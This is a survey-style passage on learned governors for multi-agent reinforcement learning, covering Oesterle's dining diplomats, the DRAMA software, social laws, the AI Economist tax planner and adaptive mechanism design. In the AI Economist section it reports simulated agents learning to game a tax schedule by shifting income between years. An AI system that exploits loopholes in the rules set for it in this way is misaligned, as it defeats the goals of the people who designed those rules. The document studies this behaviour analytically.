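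Reinforcement learning can also smooth out the jump in welfare that a ban causes, by having the governor randomise. In the three-action game, welfare is 2 without a ban and 4 when the governor forbids c. Suppose the governor forbids c with probability p, and the agents see the permitted set before they act and have learned how to respond to it. Average welfare is then 2 + 2p. Each small increase in p raises average welfare slightly, so the governor can move gradually towards a permanent ban. It still has to try the ban a few times to find out that it works.

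Randomising does not help if the agents respond to the probability itself. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) gives an example in which a leader commits to playing one of two actions with probability p, and the follower knows p but not the outcome of the draw. The leader earns 3 + p when p is below 1/2 and 1 + p when it is above. Its best policy is therefore at the edge of a sudden drop in its payoff, at p = 1/2. A governor could face the same problem if its agents had to commit before knowing what it would forbid that day.

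### The dining diplomats

Oesterle and colleagues tested their governor on a game they call the dining diplomats' problem. The agents sit in a circle, and each plays one of several cards at every step. An agent sees only its own card and those of its two neighbours, while the governor sees the whole circle. The aim is for everyone to play the same card.

The global reward is 1 if all the cards in the circle match and 0 otherwise. Each agent separately receives a local reward of 1 if its card matches both neighbours' cards. Oesterle and colleagues compared three systems.

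| System | Agents' reward | Governor's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Ungoverned | local | no governor |
| "Fully controlled" | global | global |
| Governed | local | global |

The governor and the agents both learned by proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that limits how far each update can move a policy. The experiment covered four sizes of the game, with ten runs of 5 million steps for each size. The table below gives the results and the probability of a match if everybody plays at random.

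| | Tiny | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 |
| Cards to choose from | 3 | 5 | 7 | 10 |
| Three neighbours match by chance | 1 in 9 | 1 in 25 | 1 in 49 | 1 in 100 |
| All agents match by chance | 1 in 81 | 1 in 2 million | 1 in 7 × 10¹¹ | 1 in 10¹⁹ |
| Global success, ungoverned | good but imperfect | some | none | none |
| Global success, "fully controlled" | almost perfect | good | about half the governed level | none |
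| Global success, governed | almost perfect | good | highest of the three | above 15–20% of steps in four of ten runs |
| Degree of restriction, governed | just under 67% | mostly 40–60%, sometimes 80% | below the maximum of 86% | about 50% |

Results varied a lot between runs of the same system, so the averages do not describe a typical run. In the largest game, six of the ten governed runs did not reach the 15–20% level.

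Oesterle and colleagues conclude that the governor learned to leave the agents some freedom because this works better than dictating every action, although it was not explicitly rewarded for doing so. They attribute this to the complementary abilities of the governor and the agents. The governor can identify the best overall outcome but not how to bring it about, while the agents can coordinate with their neighbours but cannot observe the whole circle.

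This is plausible, but the experiment does not show that partial freedom beats full control. Full control has a perfect policy at every game size, in which the governor permits only card 1, everyone plays it, and the global reward is 1 at every step. The governor in the "fully controlled" system could have adopted this policy but failed to learn it in the larger games. A person writing the rule by hand would have avoided this failure.

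The governor of the "fully controlled" system could also permit any number of cards, so it did not have to dictate the agents' actions. Oesterle and colleagues report that the degree of restriction was roughly equal in the two systems with a governor. The two systems differed in the rewards the agents learned from. In the largest game, an agent in the governed system that plays at random among random neighbours receives its local reward about once in 100 steps, which is often enough to learn from. An agent in the "fully controlled" system would have to wait about 10¹⁹ steps for its first reward, and so would its governor. The better results of the governed system may simply reflect these more informative rewards.

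Every governor started with random restrictions, which forbid about half the cards, so a governor that learned nothing would stay near a 50% degree of restriction. A result of about 50% is therefore not clear evidence that the governor learned to leave the agents some freedom.

The comparison between the governed and ungoverned systems is easier to interpret, because the agents had the same local rewards in both. Without a governor, agents can form blocks that each agree on a different card, and only agents at the borders between blocks have a reason to change. The governed system reached full agreement in the medium and large games, where the ungoverned one never did, so the governor clearly helped, though it is less clear how. If it only gave all the agents the same five cards out of ten, the chance that three neighbours match at random would rise from 1 in 100 to 1 in 25. A governor that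 picked five cards at random and never learned would raise that chance just as much, but Oesterle and colleagues did not test one.

The game is also an easy case for governance because the governor and the agents want nearly the same thing. Every agent receives its highest reward when all the cards match. On the stock exchange that motivated the work, however, some traders may profit from the price swings that the operator wants to prevent. Oesterle and colleagues leave conflicting goals to future work.

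### How much restriction is worth its cost

The governor in this game could forbid as much as it liked without losing any reward. Oesterle and colleagues also tried charging it for restrictions, by changing its reward from u to

u′ = u − ωr,

where r is the degree of restriction and ω is a fixed weight. This worked badly. The governor dropped nearly all its restrictions early in training and only later introduced new, more effective ones. In many runs it never earned any reward for coordination, even in small games, and the average success rate was much lower than without the penalty.

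The likely cause is that u is almost always 0 at first, while the penalty applies at every step, so the governor learns only to forbid less. It then stops trying the restrictions that could have raised u. Starting the penalty's weight at zero and increasing it after the governor has learned to coordinate the agents might avoid this. The counting governor avoids the problem by trying to keep expected harm within a limit using few bans, so no one has to decide how many bans a given reduction in harm is worth.

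Oesterle's thesis describes the trade-off between restriction and improvement at its two extremes. A governor that forbids nothing improves nothing, while one that permits each agent exactly one action can bring about the best possible outcome if it knows what that outcome is. Between these extremes, more restriction does not necessarily bring more improvement. In the three-action game, all bans on a single action have the same degree of restriction, but their effects on welfare differ widely. The degree of restriction is easy to compute, but it gives every action the same weight, regardless of how much agents want or need it.

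Besides respect for the agents' freedom, Oesterle gives practical reasons to prefer fewer restrictions. A governor that does not know the agents' preferences cannot maximise their welfare by choosing for them. A market with many prohibitions attracts fewer traders. And many agents searching for good actions at once may find some that a single governor would miss.

*Social Laws for Multi-agent Coordination in Stochastic Environments* (Fernandez, Probine and colleagues, 2026) measures how much a law restricts agents by what each can still achieve. Eᵢ is the reward that agent i could expect under the law if it planned as though all the others followed a simple default, such as standing still. The paper compares Eᵢ with what the agent would receive if every agent planned this way and they all acted together. A law is α-robust if every agent keeps at least a share α of its Eᵢ. An agent that plans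 alone can therefore expect at least that share, as long as the others do the same and everyone obeys the law.

A speed limit of 10 miles per hour, for example, would give self-driving cars a high α, because they would rarely get in each other's way, but a low Eᵢ, because every journey would be slow. Fernandez and colleagues also describe two agents who want to swap opposite corners of a two-by-two grid. Without a law, neither can rule out a collision, so neither can guarantee itself more than zero. If the law permits only clockwise moves, both arrive. The method checks a proposed law and requires a complete model of the environment. It does not search for or learn laws, and they leave the choice between competing laws to the designer.

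### Learned restrictions in DRAMA

Most software for multi-agent reinforcement learning did not support a governor. In *DRAMA at the PettingZoo*, Oesterle, Grams and Bartelt (2024) added this support to PettingZoo, a widely used library in which agents and environment take turns. Their extension, DRAMA, treats the governor, called a restrictor, as another agent whose actions are restrictions. Before an agent's turn, the restrictor chooses a set of permitted actions, which the agent receives as part of its observation. Any learning algorithm that can train an agent can therefore, in principle, train a governor. By default, the governor's reward is the sum of the agents' rewards.

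The usual way to represent a restriction is a list that marks every action as permitted or forbidden. This is impractical for the video game Dota 2, where a learning program had 1,837,080 actions to choose from, and impossible when actions are continuous. DRAMA can instead store only the permitted actions, or the permitted intervals of a continuous range.

Oesterle reports three experiments with the software. In the Cournot game, where two firms choose how much to produce, the governor watches until their choices settle. It then estimates the maximum price and the unit cost, calculates the best restriction and imposes it at iteration 40. The firms adapt, and their joint profit rises sharply. The governor already knows the form of the game and learns only these two numbers.

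A second experiment trains a governor to close roads in Braess' network. The governor observes the current travel times and chooses which of the five roads to open, always leaving at least one route. It uses a deep Q-network, which estimates the long-run reward of each choice and comes to favour the one with the highest estimate. Over 500,000 steps, the governor learned to close the link between junctions 1 and 2, and the average travel time fell from about 17 to about 15, the lowest possible for this network.

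The governor received no hint about which road to close, so it learned the restriction from experience. But the problem was small. Only 15 combinations of open roads leave a route from start to finish, and testing each for 5,000 steps would have taken 75,000 steps. The drivers all made the same journey and followed a fixed rule of taking the quickest available route. Oesterle did not train a governor on the Double Braess network, where observing the traffic would give it an advantage over a fixed rule.

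A real city could not learn this way either. At one combination of closures an hour, 500,000 trials would take 57 years. Oesterle notes that a governor for real agents has to set sensible rules from the first day, which in practice means training it in simulation or starting it with rules that people already accept.

*Overcoming the Price of Anarchy by Steering with Recommendations* (2025) studies Braess' network with drivers who learn. Its governor recommends routes instead of closing roads. Over 10,000 learning steps, optimised recommendations led to higher welfare than random ones or none, whatever the number of drivers. Recommendations need no enforcement, but they work only as long as drivers find them worth taking into account.

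The third DRAMA experiment trains an agent instead of a governor. The agent has to cross a 15-by-15 field with seven obstacles it cannot see, while the software forbids any direction that would lead to a collision. An agent that received these restrictions and took the permitted direction closest to its preferred one reached its goal much more often than an agent that did not receive them. The restricted agent still took many more steps than the shortest path required.

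A governor that improves its rules will impose restrictions that agents have never met. *Dynamic Interval Restrictions on Action Spaces in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) plans a test of this situation, in which agents train with every action on their best route available and face random restrictions only afterwards. The paper reports finding no earlier research on the question. Most of the learning methods it examines take the restriction as an input, so they need varied restrictions in training. If agents respond clumsily to an unfamiliar rule, the governor may reject the rule for that reason alone.

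### When agents can disobey

All of these governors depend on agents being unable to take a forbidden action. Research on electronic institutions distinguishes norms, which agents can break, from rules, which the institution makes impossible to break. The Governed Multi-Agent System has only rules. *A Truthful Multiunit Profit-Optimal Mechanism for Synthesizing Social Laws* (2026) describes unconditional obedience as a basic assumption of the field since Shoham and Tennenholtz, and the need to relax it as urgent. Fernandez and colleagues (2026) also assume unconditional obedience.

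In DRAMA, the designer has to decide what happens when an agent attempts a forbidden action. By default the program stops with an error. It can also replace the action with a random permitted one or with the nearest permitted one. Replacement keeps the system running, but a learning agent that does not know about the substitution will attribute the results to the action it chose.

A platform that processes every action can make such substitutions, but a road authority cannot. Oesterle writes that enforcement ultimately rests on physical power, so any real scheme needs a planned series of responses to disobedience. These usually start with fines or other sanctions, whose effect again depends on how much each agent minds losing money.

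Fernandez and colleagues cite earlier work on k-robustness, which measures how well a system of norms still functions when a given number of agents ignore it. None of the Mannheim experiments includes such agents. They could matter a great deal in the three-action game, for example, where an agent that ignores the ban gains at the expense of an opponent that obeys it.

Even perfect enforcement covers only the actions the governor has defined. If an exchange rejects orders above a certain size, a trader can split a large order into many small ones. The trader then obeys the rule at every step and may still move the price almost as much.

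### Related work from 2025 and 2026

Recent research has covered parts of this programme, but mostly without a governor that learns which actions to forbid. *Norm-Governed Multi-Agent Decision-Making in Simulator-Coupled Environments* (2025) simulates a reinsurance market whose participants follow fixed, hand-written policies. It names learning as the natural next step and suggests combining it with safety constraints enforced at run time and with human authority over high-stakes decisions.

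*What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) reviews several methods from a related line of work, which creates norms while a system is running. One method, IRON, by Morales and colleagues, generates norms that do not conflict and tries to keep only those needed for coordination. Another, by Riad and Golpayegani, reuses solutions from similar past cases, as Bou and colleagues did, and judges them by a utility function that combines the goals of the system and the agents. The paper also reports that finding even a single conditional norm that correctly separates good from bad recorded behaviour is NP-complete.

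*Dynamic Governance of Multi-LLM Agent Systems for Collaborative Conversational Outcomes* (2026) describes a controller that steers independent agents built on large language models towards a shared result without retraining them, for instance in a sales conversation where one agent guides and the other resists. The controller accounts only for the immediate effect of an intervention. The paper suggests simulating three to five turns ahead so that it can act before resistance grows.

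In *A Stackelberg Framework for Resource-Aware LLM Agents*, Wang (2026) trains a governor that uses incentives instead of bans. The agent decides how much of a conversation to keep in view, how detailed its prompts should be and how much to use its tools. More of each may improve the answer but also uses more tokens, the units of text by which providers charge. The governor sets a quality target and a subsidy s between 0 and 1, and the agent then chooses as if a token cost of T were (1 − s)T.

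Wang first uses recorded examples to train a model of how the agent responds to targets and subsidies, then trains the governor against this model. This saves many trials on the real system, but the governor may learn to exploit errors in the model. Wang therefore calibrates the result with real calls to the language model and limits the agent's choices to a range that worked well in practice. Over 300 test turns, the adjusted governor reduced the average token cost by 17.4% compared with a cautious baseline, with no statistically significant difference in quality.

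Wang also replaces a hard budget limit in the governor's objective with a penalty that grows gradually, which removes one source of sudden jumps. The method still doesn't handle changes in the agent's responses while Wang collects the data and trains the governor, because it assumes that they stay the same. Wang warns that an update to the language model, its prompts or its tools could break this assumption.

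## The AI Economist: a tax policy trained together with the taxpayers

Wang's governor relied on a fixed model of the agents, but a tax authority cannot, because people change how much they work when tax rates change. In *The AI Economist*, Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2020) therefore used reinforcement learning to train a simulated government and its taxpayers together. They revised the economy, the training and the comparisons in a second preprint (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2021) and published the revised work in *Science Advances* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2022). The 2021 and 2022 versions report the same experiments as each other, but their figures differ from those of 2020.

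### An economy of gatherers and builders

In the basic version, four agents move around a 25-by-25 grid, where wood and stone appear at random in certain places. An agent can turn one unit of each into a house, which earns it coins. The agents differ in building skill, so in the 2020 version they earn 11.3, 13.3, 16.5 and 22.2 coins per house. They can also trade wood and stone in an open market, at prices of up to 10 coins. Every activity takes labour. In the 2021 settings, building a house takes 2.1 units, a move 0.21 and a trade 0.05.

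The agents learn to specialise without being assigned occupations. The less skilled ones gather and sell materials, while the most skilled one buys materials and builds.

An episode lasts 1,000 steps, divided into ten tax years. At the start of each year, the governor sets a marginal tax rate for each of seven income brackets. The brackets copy the US federal schedule of 2018, with one coin for every $1,000, so their boundaries lie at about 10, 39, 84, 161, 204 and 510 coins. A marginal rate applies only to the part of an income that falls within its bracket. The tax on an income z is therefore

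T(z) = Σ_b τ_b × (the part of z that lies in bracket b),

where τ_b is the rate for bracket b. The US rates for the lowest three brackets are 10%, 12% and 22%, so an agent that earns 50 coins pays about 6.9. At the end of the year, the simulation collects the taxes and divides the revenue equally among the agents.

The governor chooses each rate from 0% to 100% in steps of five percentage points, which gives about 1.8 billion possible schedules. It sees each agent's coins, materials and previous year's income, as well as the market's prices and offers. It cannot see an agent's skill or how much it has worked, so it has to tax a low income the same way whether the agent has low skill or chose to work less.

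### What the two sides maximise

After t steps, the utility of agent i is

uᵢ,ₜ = (Cᵢ,ₜ^(1−η) − 1) / (1 − η) − Lᵢ,ₜ,

where C is the agent's coins and L its total labour so far. The constant η, 0.23 in the 2021 settings, makes each additional coin worth a little less than the one before. The agent's reward at each step is the change in its utility, so it maximises

E[ uᵢ,₀ + Σₜ γᵗ (uᵢ,ₜ − uᵢ,ₜ₋₁) ].

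The governor's objective has the same form, with social welfare W in place of the agent's utility:

E[ W₀ + Σₜ γᵗ (Wₜ − Wₜ₋₁) ].

Without the discount factor γ, the changes would simply add up to the final value of u or W.

Zheng and colleagues use two definitions of W. One is productivity multiplied by equality. Productivity is the total number of coins, and equality is

1 − N/(N − 1) × (Gini index),

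where N is the number of agents and the Gini index measures inequality by the average difference between pairs of agents. Equality is 1 when everyone has the same number of coins and 0 when one agent has them all. The other definition is a weighted sum of the agents' utilities, with weights proportional to 1/C, so that poorer agents count for more. The 2022 article calls this sum utilitarian, although a classical utilitarian would weight everyone equally.

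The product looks like a neutral compromise, but it contains a strong value judgement. For four agents ranked from poorest to richest, it simplifies to

W = 2C₁ + (4/3)C₂ + (2/3)C₃ + 0 × C₄.

The richest agent's coins add nothing to the reward until the governor redistributes them. Labour isn't counted either, so the governor isn't penalised if agents work much harder for a few more coins. The weighted sum does include labour, which the governor cannot observe. The simulator can calculate that sum during training, but a real government would have to estimate it.

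### Why joint training is unstable

When the governor and the agents learn at the same time, each must adapt to the other's changing behaviour, and the worst problems come early in training. Untrained agents spend labour on nearly everything they do and seldom earn anything. An untrained governor sets tax rates at random, so it often takes most of the little they earn. Doing nothing then gives the agents a better reward than working. The training algorithm, PPO, learns only from what the agents currently do, so agents that have stopped working may never discover that working would be worthwhile under a lower tax. The governor then can't improve either, because no tax rate raises revenue from agents without incomes.

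Zheng and colleagues avoid this with a curriculum, which means training on easy versions of a problem before hard ones. The agents first train without taxes for 50 million steps, while the penalty for labour gradually rises to its full level. (The table of settings in the 2021 preprint gives 25 million.) Taxes then begin with a maximum rate of 10%, which rises to 100% over 27 million steps.

During this period the governor's choices stay close to random because of entropy regularisation. The entropy of a policy π is

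H = −Σₐ π(a) log π(a),

which is zero if the policy always picks the same action and highest if it picks all of them equally often. The training objective includes a bonus proportional to H, which rewards the governor for spreading its choices. The bonus is large at first and shrinks over 50 million steps. The governor starts to optimise its taxes in earnest after about 30 million. When the researchers reduced the bonus too quickly, the governor failed to improve.

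The random taxes also help the agents learn how to respond to many different schedules instead of just one, because each agent observes the current tax rates. The agents therefore learn an approximation of L(ρ), their behaviour as a function of the rule, and the governor can compare schedules without a complete training run for each. Some instability remains, and the governor's score still swings widely early in training.

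### The training algorithm

The 2021 preprint describes the procedure, which runs in 30 copies of the economy at once. The governor has its own neural network, and all the agents share a second one.

1. Every agent chooses an action based on what it observes, including its own skill and the current tax rates.
2. If a tax year is beginning, the governor chooses the seven rates. Otherwise it only updates its memory of what it has seen.
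3. The simulation carries out the actions and calculates everyone's rewards.
4. If the tax year is ending, the simulation collects the taxes, shares out the revenue and calculates the rewards after tax.
5. The program stores the observations, actions and rewards, separately for the agents and the governor.
6. After 200 steps, PPO uses these records to update both networks, with 40 small updates for the agents and four for the governor. The program then deletes the records.
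7. The procedure returns to step 1, with a fresh economy whenever an episode has ended, until rewards stop improving.

The agents thus learn faster than the governor, but it always changes the rules again before they finish learning. Other methods hold each rule fixed until the agents' behavior has settled. Training with taxes lasts a billion steps, or ten million simulated tax years.

### A check against economic theory

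The main rival to the learned policy is a formula that the economist Emmanuel Saez published in 2001. It gives the best marginal tax rate at an income z as

τ(z) = (1 − G(z)) / (1 − G(z) + a(z)e(z)).

G(z) is the weight that society gives to an extra coin for people who earn more than z. The quantity a(z) compares the number of people earning about z with the number earning more. The elasticity e(z) measures how strongly people respond to taxes, as the percentage by which income rises when they keep 1% more of each additional coin. The formula gives high tax rates where society gives little weight to those earning more than z and where people hardly respond to taxes.

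Zheng and colleagues first tested their method in an economy that fits the formula's assumptions. A hundred agents with different hourly wages each choose once how many hours to work, and nobody's choice affects anyone else's earnings. Working h hours lowers an agent's utility by 0.0005 × h^3.5, which implies an elasticity of 0.4, so a marginal rate of 50% reduces hours by about a quarter. The learned tax schedule closely matched the formula's, and the difference in welfare was not statistically significant. Welfare was much lower with no taxes or with the US schedule.

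The training method can therefore find a known optimum in an easy case that has no trade or series of tax years. In the larger economy nobody knows the optimum, so the researchers could only compare the learned policy with other policies.

### Results in the larger economy

The table shows by how much the learned taxes beat the Saez formula on each measure of welfare.

| Measure of welfare | 2020 version, 4 agents | 2022 version, 4 agents | 2022 version, 10 agents |
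|---|---|---|---|
| Equality × productivity | 16% | over 12% | 8.6% |
| Weighted sum of utilities | not used in training | over 8% | over 2% |

The tax policy learned by Zheng and colleagues in 2020 raised equality by 47% and lowered productivity by 11% compared with no taxes. The 2022 version tested six combinations of map and population, and the learned taxes produced the highest welfare in each. Their lead was statistically significant in every comparison except the one with the US schedule, on the product measure, in one of the ten-agent economies.

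The size of the gain depends on how well the researchers applied the formula, which needs an estimate of the elasticity. In 2020 they estimated it from recent incomes and tax rates. In later versions, they found that this kind of estimate gave about 0.87, while a value of about 3 worked best. If G is 0.25 and a is 2, for example, the formula gives a tax rate of 30% with an elasticity of 0.87 and 11% with an elasticity of 3. The later comparisons use the best value, which is fairer to the formula and may be one reason the gain fell from 16% to 12%, though the simulated economy had also changed.

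Zheng and colleagues attribute much of the mismatch to trade. When the governor raises the rate on incomes between 204 and 510 coins, the most skilled builder buys less wood and stone. Prices fall, and the two least skilled agents earn less, although their incomes are far below that bracket. The Saez formula leaves out this effect because it assumes each person responds to taxes independently.

The formula maximises a weighted sum of utilities, so even when well tuned it is at a disadvantage on the product measure. The 8% gain is therefore closer to a like-for-like comparison than the 12% gain. The US schedule is an even weaker baseline, because nobody designed it for this economy.

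In the four-agent economy of 2022, the learned schedule taxed incomes between 39 and 160 coins most heavily and incomes just below and above this range most lightly. It was neither progressive, with rates that rise with income, nor regressive, with rates that fall. The most skilled agent transferred 46% more to the others than under the rival policies, and the less skilled agents earned 9% more from trade.

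Repeated training runs in the same economy produced similar schedules, but different economies produced very different ones. On some maps, water separates an area with both materials from one with only stone. When the two most skilled agents lived in the richer area, the governor trained on the product measure taxed incomes of 204 to 510 coins at lower rates than incomes below 84. Otherwise, it taxed them at higher rates. Zheng and colleagues say they cannot explain these schedules intuitively and regard the differences as evidence that the method adapts. But if moving a few agents across the water can reverse the schedule, a small error in the map could too.

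### Shifting income between tax years

The agents also learned to pay less tax. Suppose the rate is 50% on the first 100 coins of annual income and 10% on the rest. An agent that earns 100 coins in each of two years pays 100 in total. If it earns 200 in one year and nothing in the other, it pays only 60. High-income agents discovered this by themselves and alternated between years of high and low earnings. They did so under the learned taxes and the Saez formula, both of which had lower rates on some high incomes, but not under the progressive US schedule, which taxes uneven incomes more than steady ones.

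Zheng and colleagues call this tax gaming rather than evasion because the agents report all their income. The learned policy did not stop it and lost more revenue as gaming increased, but still collected more than any of the other policies. The governor could have removed the incentive with a single flat rate, but it had trained alongside agents that gamed the system, so its estimate of each schedule's value already included the losses. It apparently did better by tolerating some gaming. Taxing income averaged over several years might have removed the incentive without requiring a flat rate, but the governor could set only annual rates.

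### A trial with people

Only the 2020 version includes an experiment with human players. Zheng and colleagues recruited people in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Groups of four played five-minute games under the different tax policies in random order. Each player received $5 plus a bonus that depended on their utility in the game, for an average of $11.26.

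The researchers simplified the game for people. They removed trade because none of the interfaces they tried was usable, and they made building the only action that counted as labour. People also earned less than the simulated agents, so the researchers divided the tax bracket boundaries by three. They used a fixed tax schedule from the simulations, called "Camelback" after its two humps, without further training.

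In the first batch, with 58 players, Camelback did about as well as the Saez formula on equality times productivity, and significantly better than no taxes. In the second batch, it did significantly better than all three alternatives on the weighted sum of utilities.

This is encouraging because some people behaved in ways the simulated agents had not learned, such as blocking others' access to materials or trapping them in corners. But the game left out trade, which was supposed to give the learned policy its advantage over the formula. The researchers also excluded 14 of the 125 games because total earnings were below 1,000 coins. They wanted to remove games with connection problems or inactive players, but the tax itself could also have caused low earnings. The governor did not learn during the trial, so the experiment tested a tax schedule and not the joint training that produced it.

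### What the results depend on

Zheng and colleagues state that their simulation lacks a basis in real-world data and that their conclusions do not apply to real economies. But they claim that the method escapes the Lucas critique, the objection that past data cannot predict how people will respond to a new policy. The simulated agents respond to each new policy, but only in ways that the simulator allows. They cannot change their skills, hide income or emigrate, for example. More actions could be added, but this would make training harder. Until then, the omissions are likely to bias the governor towards taxes that people could avoid in reality, because such taxes look harmless in the simulation.

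Which tax policy does better also depends on the welfare function. The Saez formula always beat the US schedule on the weighted sum of utilities, but often lost to it on the product. The researchers respond that their method can maximise any objective. That is an advantage over a formula derived for one kind of objective, but someone still has to choose the objective.

A more technical objection is that nobody has shown the agents responded to the taxes as well as they could. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, points out that the two sides train against each other's current behaviour, and that the researchers never name the equilibrium they expect to reach. In most of this literature, he writes, convergence means only that training has stopped changing the policy. If the agents had not found the best ways to avoid a tax, the simulation would overstate the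 tax's benefits.

The match with theory in the simple economy and the similar schedules from repeated runs are partial answers. A more direct test would hold the taxes and all but one of the agents fixed, then train the remaining agent further to see whether it could gain. According to Rawat, Curry and colleagues used tests of this kind in 2022, in an economy with 100 workers, ten firms and a government. In one variant they found several different kinds of approximate equilibria, so a governor trained towards one could be badly wrong about another.

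The shared network is a further simplification. The 2020 preprint argues that the agents still behave differently because they have different skills and see different things. But *Emergent Bartering Behaviour in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that sharing a network prevents any agent from learning something before its competitors do. In a real economy, people who can pay for tax advice would probably learn a new trick first.

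### Later tax planners

Research since 2022 has mostly kept training both levels but changed the economy or the learning method. *A Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning Study of Evolution of Communication and Teaching* (Dizaji, 2024) lets the agents vote on how to spend the revenue. *Social World Model-Augmented Mechanism Design Policy Learning* (2025) tests a newer governor on the original four-agent economy, which was also used to test an earlier incentive designer that calculates how agents will learn. *TaxAgent* (2025) criticises the assumption that taxpayers are rational and, like *LLM Economist* (2025), uses language models as the taxpayers instead. *Hierarchical Multiagent Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Group Tax Game* (2026) continues this work.

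Other researchers have made the simulated economy larger and more realistic. Rawat describes TaxAI, a simulator by Mi and colleagues (2024) with up to 10,000 households and settings based on US data. Its households choose how much to save and work, and they too learned to avoid taxes. In 2025, Mi and colleagues trained a government over 1,000 taxpayers, summarising the population as a distribution to avoid tracking every interaction between individuals. They trained the taxpayers until they were close to a best response before each update to the government. This addresses the main theoretical weakness of the original method more directly than a curriculum does.

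In that simulation, output per person was four times as high under the learned policy as under the Saez formula, and 19 times as high as under the 2022 US tax schedule. No known tax reform has had effects of that size, so the simulated economy probably responds to taxes far more strongly than a real one.

Rawat considers the original results "suggestive rather than decisive". His survey finds that curricula are necessary in practice but have little theoretical justification, and that researchers rarely test whether a different starting point would lead to a different equilibrium.

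## Incentive designers that calculate how agents will learn

The governor in the AI Economist learned by ordinary reinforcement learning, which favours actions that are soon followed by a high reward. This method can overlook a good incentive, because agents respond to a bonus only after they have collected it and learned from it. By then the governor may be trying a different bonus, which gets the credit for the improvement. If payments count as a cost, every bonus looks like a waste of money when judged by its immediate results.

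The governor can avoid this mistake by calculating how the agents will learn from an incentive and judging the incentive by what they do after that learning.

### One update in a prisoner's dilemma

In a prisoner's dilemma, two agents each choose to cooperate or defect. Suppose both get 3 if they cooperate and 1 if they defect, while a lone defector gets 4 and a lone cooperator gets 0. Agent 1 cooperates with probability p₁ and agent 2 with probability p₂, and the governor pays a bonus b to anyone who cooperates. Agent 1 can then expect

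3p₁p₂ + 4(1 − p₁)p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) + bp₁ = 1 + 3p₂ − p₁ + bp₁.

Cooperating costs an agent 1, whatever the other does, and gives the other agent 3. Without the bonus, which comes out of the governor's pocket, social welfare is

W = 2 + 2p₁ + 2p₂,

or 4p + 2 if both agents cooperate with probability p. The bonus does not appear in this formula, so as long as the agents' behaviour stays the same, no bonus has any effect on welfare.

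Each agent learns by changing a parameter θ in the direction that raises its own payoff. This parameter determines the agent's probability of cooperating, p = e^θ / (1 + e^θ). In this example, p is 0.5, and the learning rate and the bonus are both 1.

1. A small increase in θ raises p at the rate p(1 − p) = 0.25.
2. An increase in p raises the agent's payoff at the rate b − 1. The agent therefore changes θ by 0.25(b − 1).
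3. Each additional unit of bonus thus adds 0.25 to the new θ.
4. At b = 1 the update leaves θ where it was, so p still rises with θ at the rate 0.25.
5. Welfare is 4p + 2, so it rises with p at the rate 4.
6. Multiplying the three rates gives 4 × 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.25, the welfare gain per unit of bonus.

As a check, a bonus of 1.1 raises p to 0.50625 after one update, and welfare rises from 4 to 4.025.

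Each agent collects the bonus half the time, so the governor expects to pay b in total, and each unit added to the bonus costs it 1. If the governor weights its payments by α, the net gain per added unit is 0.25 − α. It should raise the bonus if α is below 0.25 and lower it if α is 1.

With α = 1, however, lowering the bonus is a mistake in the long run. Without a bonus, the agents learn to defect and welfare falls to 2. With a permanent bonus just above 1, they learn to cooperate and welfare rises to 6, while the bonus costs slightly more than 2 per round. A governor that looks only one update ahead counts the full cost of the bonus but only a small part of its benefit.

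Looking one update ahead does have an advantage, because welfare then rises gradually with the bonus instead of jumping. In the long run, a bonus of 0.9 achieves nothing and a bonus of 1.1 achieves full cooperation. But if agents start out cooperating half the time, welfare after a single update increases by about 0.25 per unit of bonus on either side of 1, so a governor that starts with a bonus of 0.5 can tell that it should raise it. The slope is about 4[p(1 − p)]², where p is the probability that an agent cooperates, so it is much flatter when agents almost always or almost never cooperate. At p = 0.01, it is only 0.0004.

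### Three games with and without a governor

Baumann, Graepel and Shawe-Taylor (2018), in *Adaptive Mechanism Design*, turned this calculation into a learning rule. The governor, which can reward or punish each agent after seeing what the agents did, changes its own parameters θ_p by

η_p Σᵢ ηᵢ (∇_p ∇ᵢ Vᵢᵖ)ᵀ ∇ᵢV.

Here V is social welfare, Vᵢᵖ is what agent i expects to receive from the governor, and η_p and ηᵢ are learning rates. ∇_p and ∇ᵢ are derivatives with respect to the governor's and agent i's parameters. The bracketed factor measures how a change in the governor's policy would alter agent i's next update, and ∇ᵢV measures how a change in agent i's parameters would affect welfare. In the worked example the two factors are 0.25 and 0.5, so each agent contributes 0.125.

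Baumann and colleagues tested the rule on three games. In each, both agents get 3 if they both cooperate and 1 if they both defect. The first was the prisoner's dilemma above. In Chicken, a lone defector gets 3.5 and a lone cooperator 2, so an agent may defect out of greed but not out of fear. In Stag Hunt, a lone defector gets 2 and a lone cooperator 0, so fear is the only reason to defect. Each agent started with a 25% chance of cooperating, and the two played 4,000 episodes. The researchers then switched the governor off for another 4,000. The table shows how often both agents cooperated at the end, with welfare (at most 6) in brackets, averaged over ten runs.

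| | Prisoner's dilemma | Chicken | Stag Hunt |
|---|---|---|---|
| No governor | 0.004% (2.02) | 3.7% (5.44) | 0.004% (2.00) |
| With the governor | 98.7% (5.98) | 99.0% (6.00) | 99.1% (5.96) |
| After switching it off | 0.48% (2.60) | 53.8% (5.73) | 99.6% (5.99) |

Both agents kept cooperating only in Stag Hunt. Mutual cooperation is an equilibrium there, so the agents needed help only to reach it. In the other two games, an agent whose opponent cooperates gains by defecting, and at least one agent learned to defect again. The governor raised welfare by about 10% in Chicken and roughly tripled it in the other games.

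Governance can be permanent without being expensive. The governor began by rewarding cooperation, which cost little because cooperation was rare. Once the agents mostly cooperated, punishing the few defections became cheaper than rewarding cooperation, and the governor's payments fell towards zero. With unlimited funds, a governor could pay each agent the sum of the others' payoffs, which would give all agents the same goal without any learning. In the prisoner's dilemma, this would cost 6 in every round of mutual cooperation.

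These results depend on exact knowledge of the agents' expected payoffs and of how those payoffs change with the agents' parameters. When the governor had to estimate the derivatives from observed play, mutual cooperation fell to 61% in the prisoner's dilemma and 52% in Chicken, though it stayed at 96% in Stag Hunt. The governor also handed out four to eleven times as much per round.

In another variant, the governor could only move rewards from one agent to the other. This restriction hardly mattered in Chicken, but cooperation in Stag Hunt fell to 69% with a standard deviation of 45 points, about what seven successful runs and three complete failures would produce. Stag Hunt requires making mutual defection less attractive for both agents at once, which redistribution cannot do.

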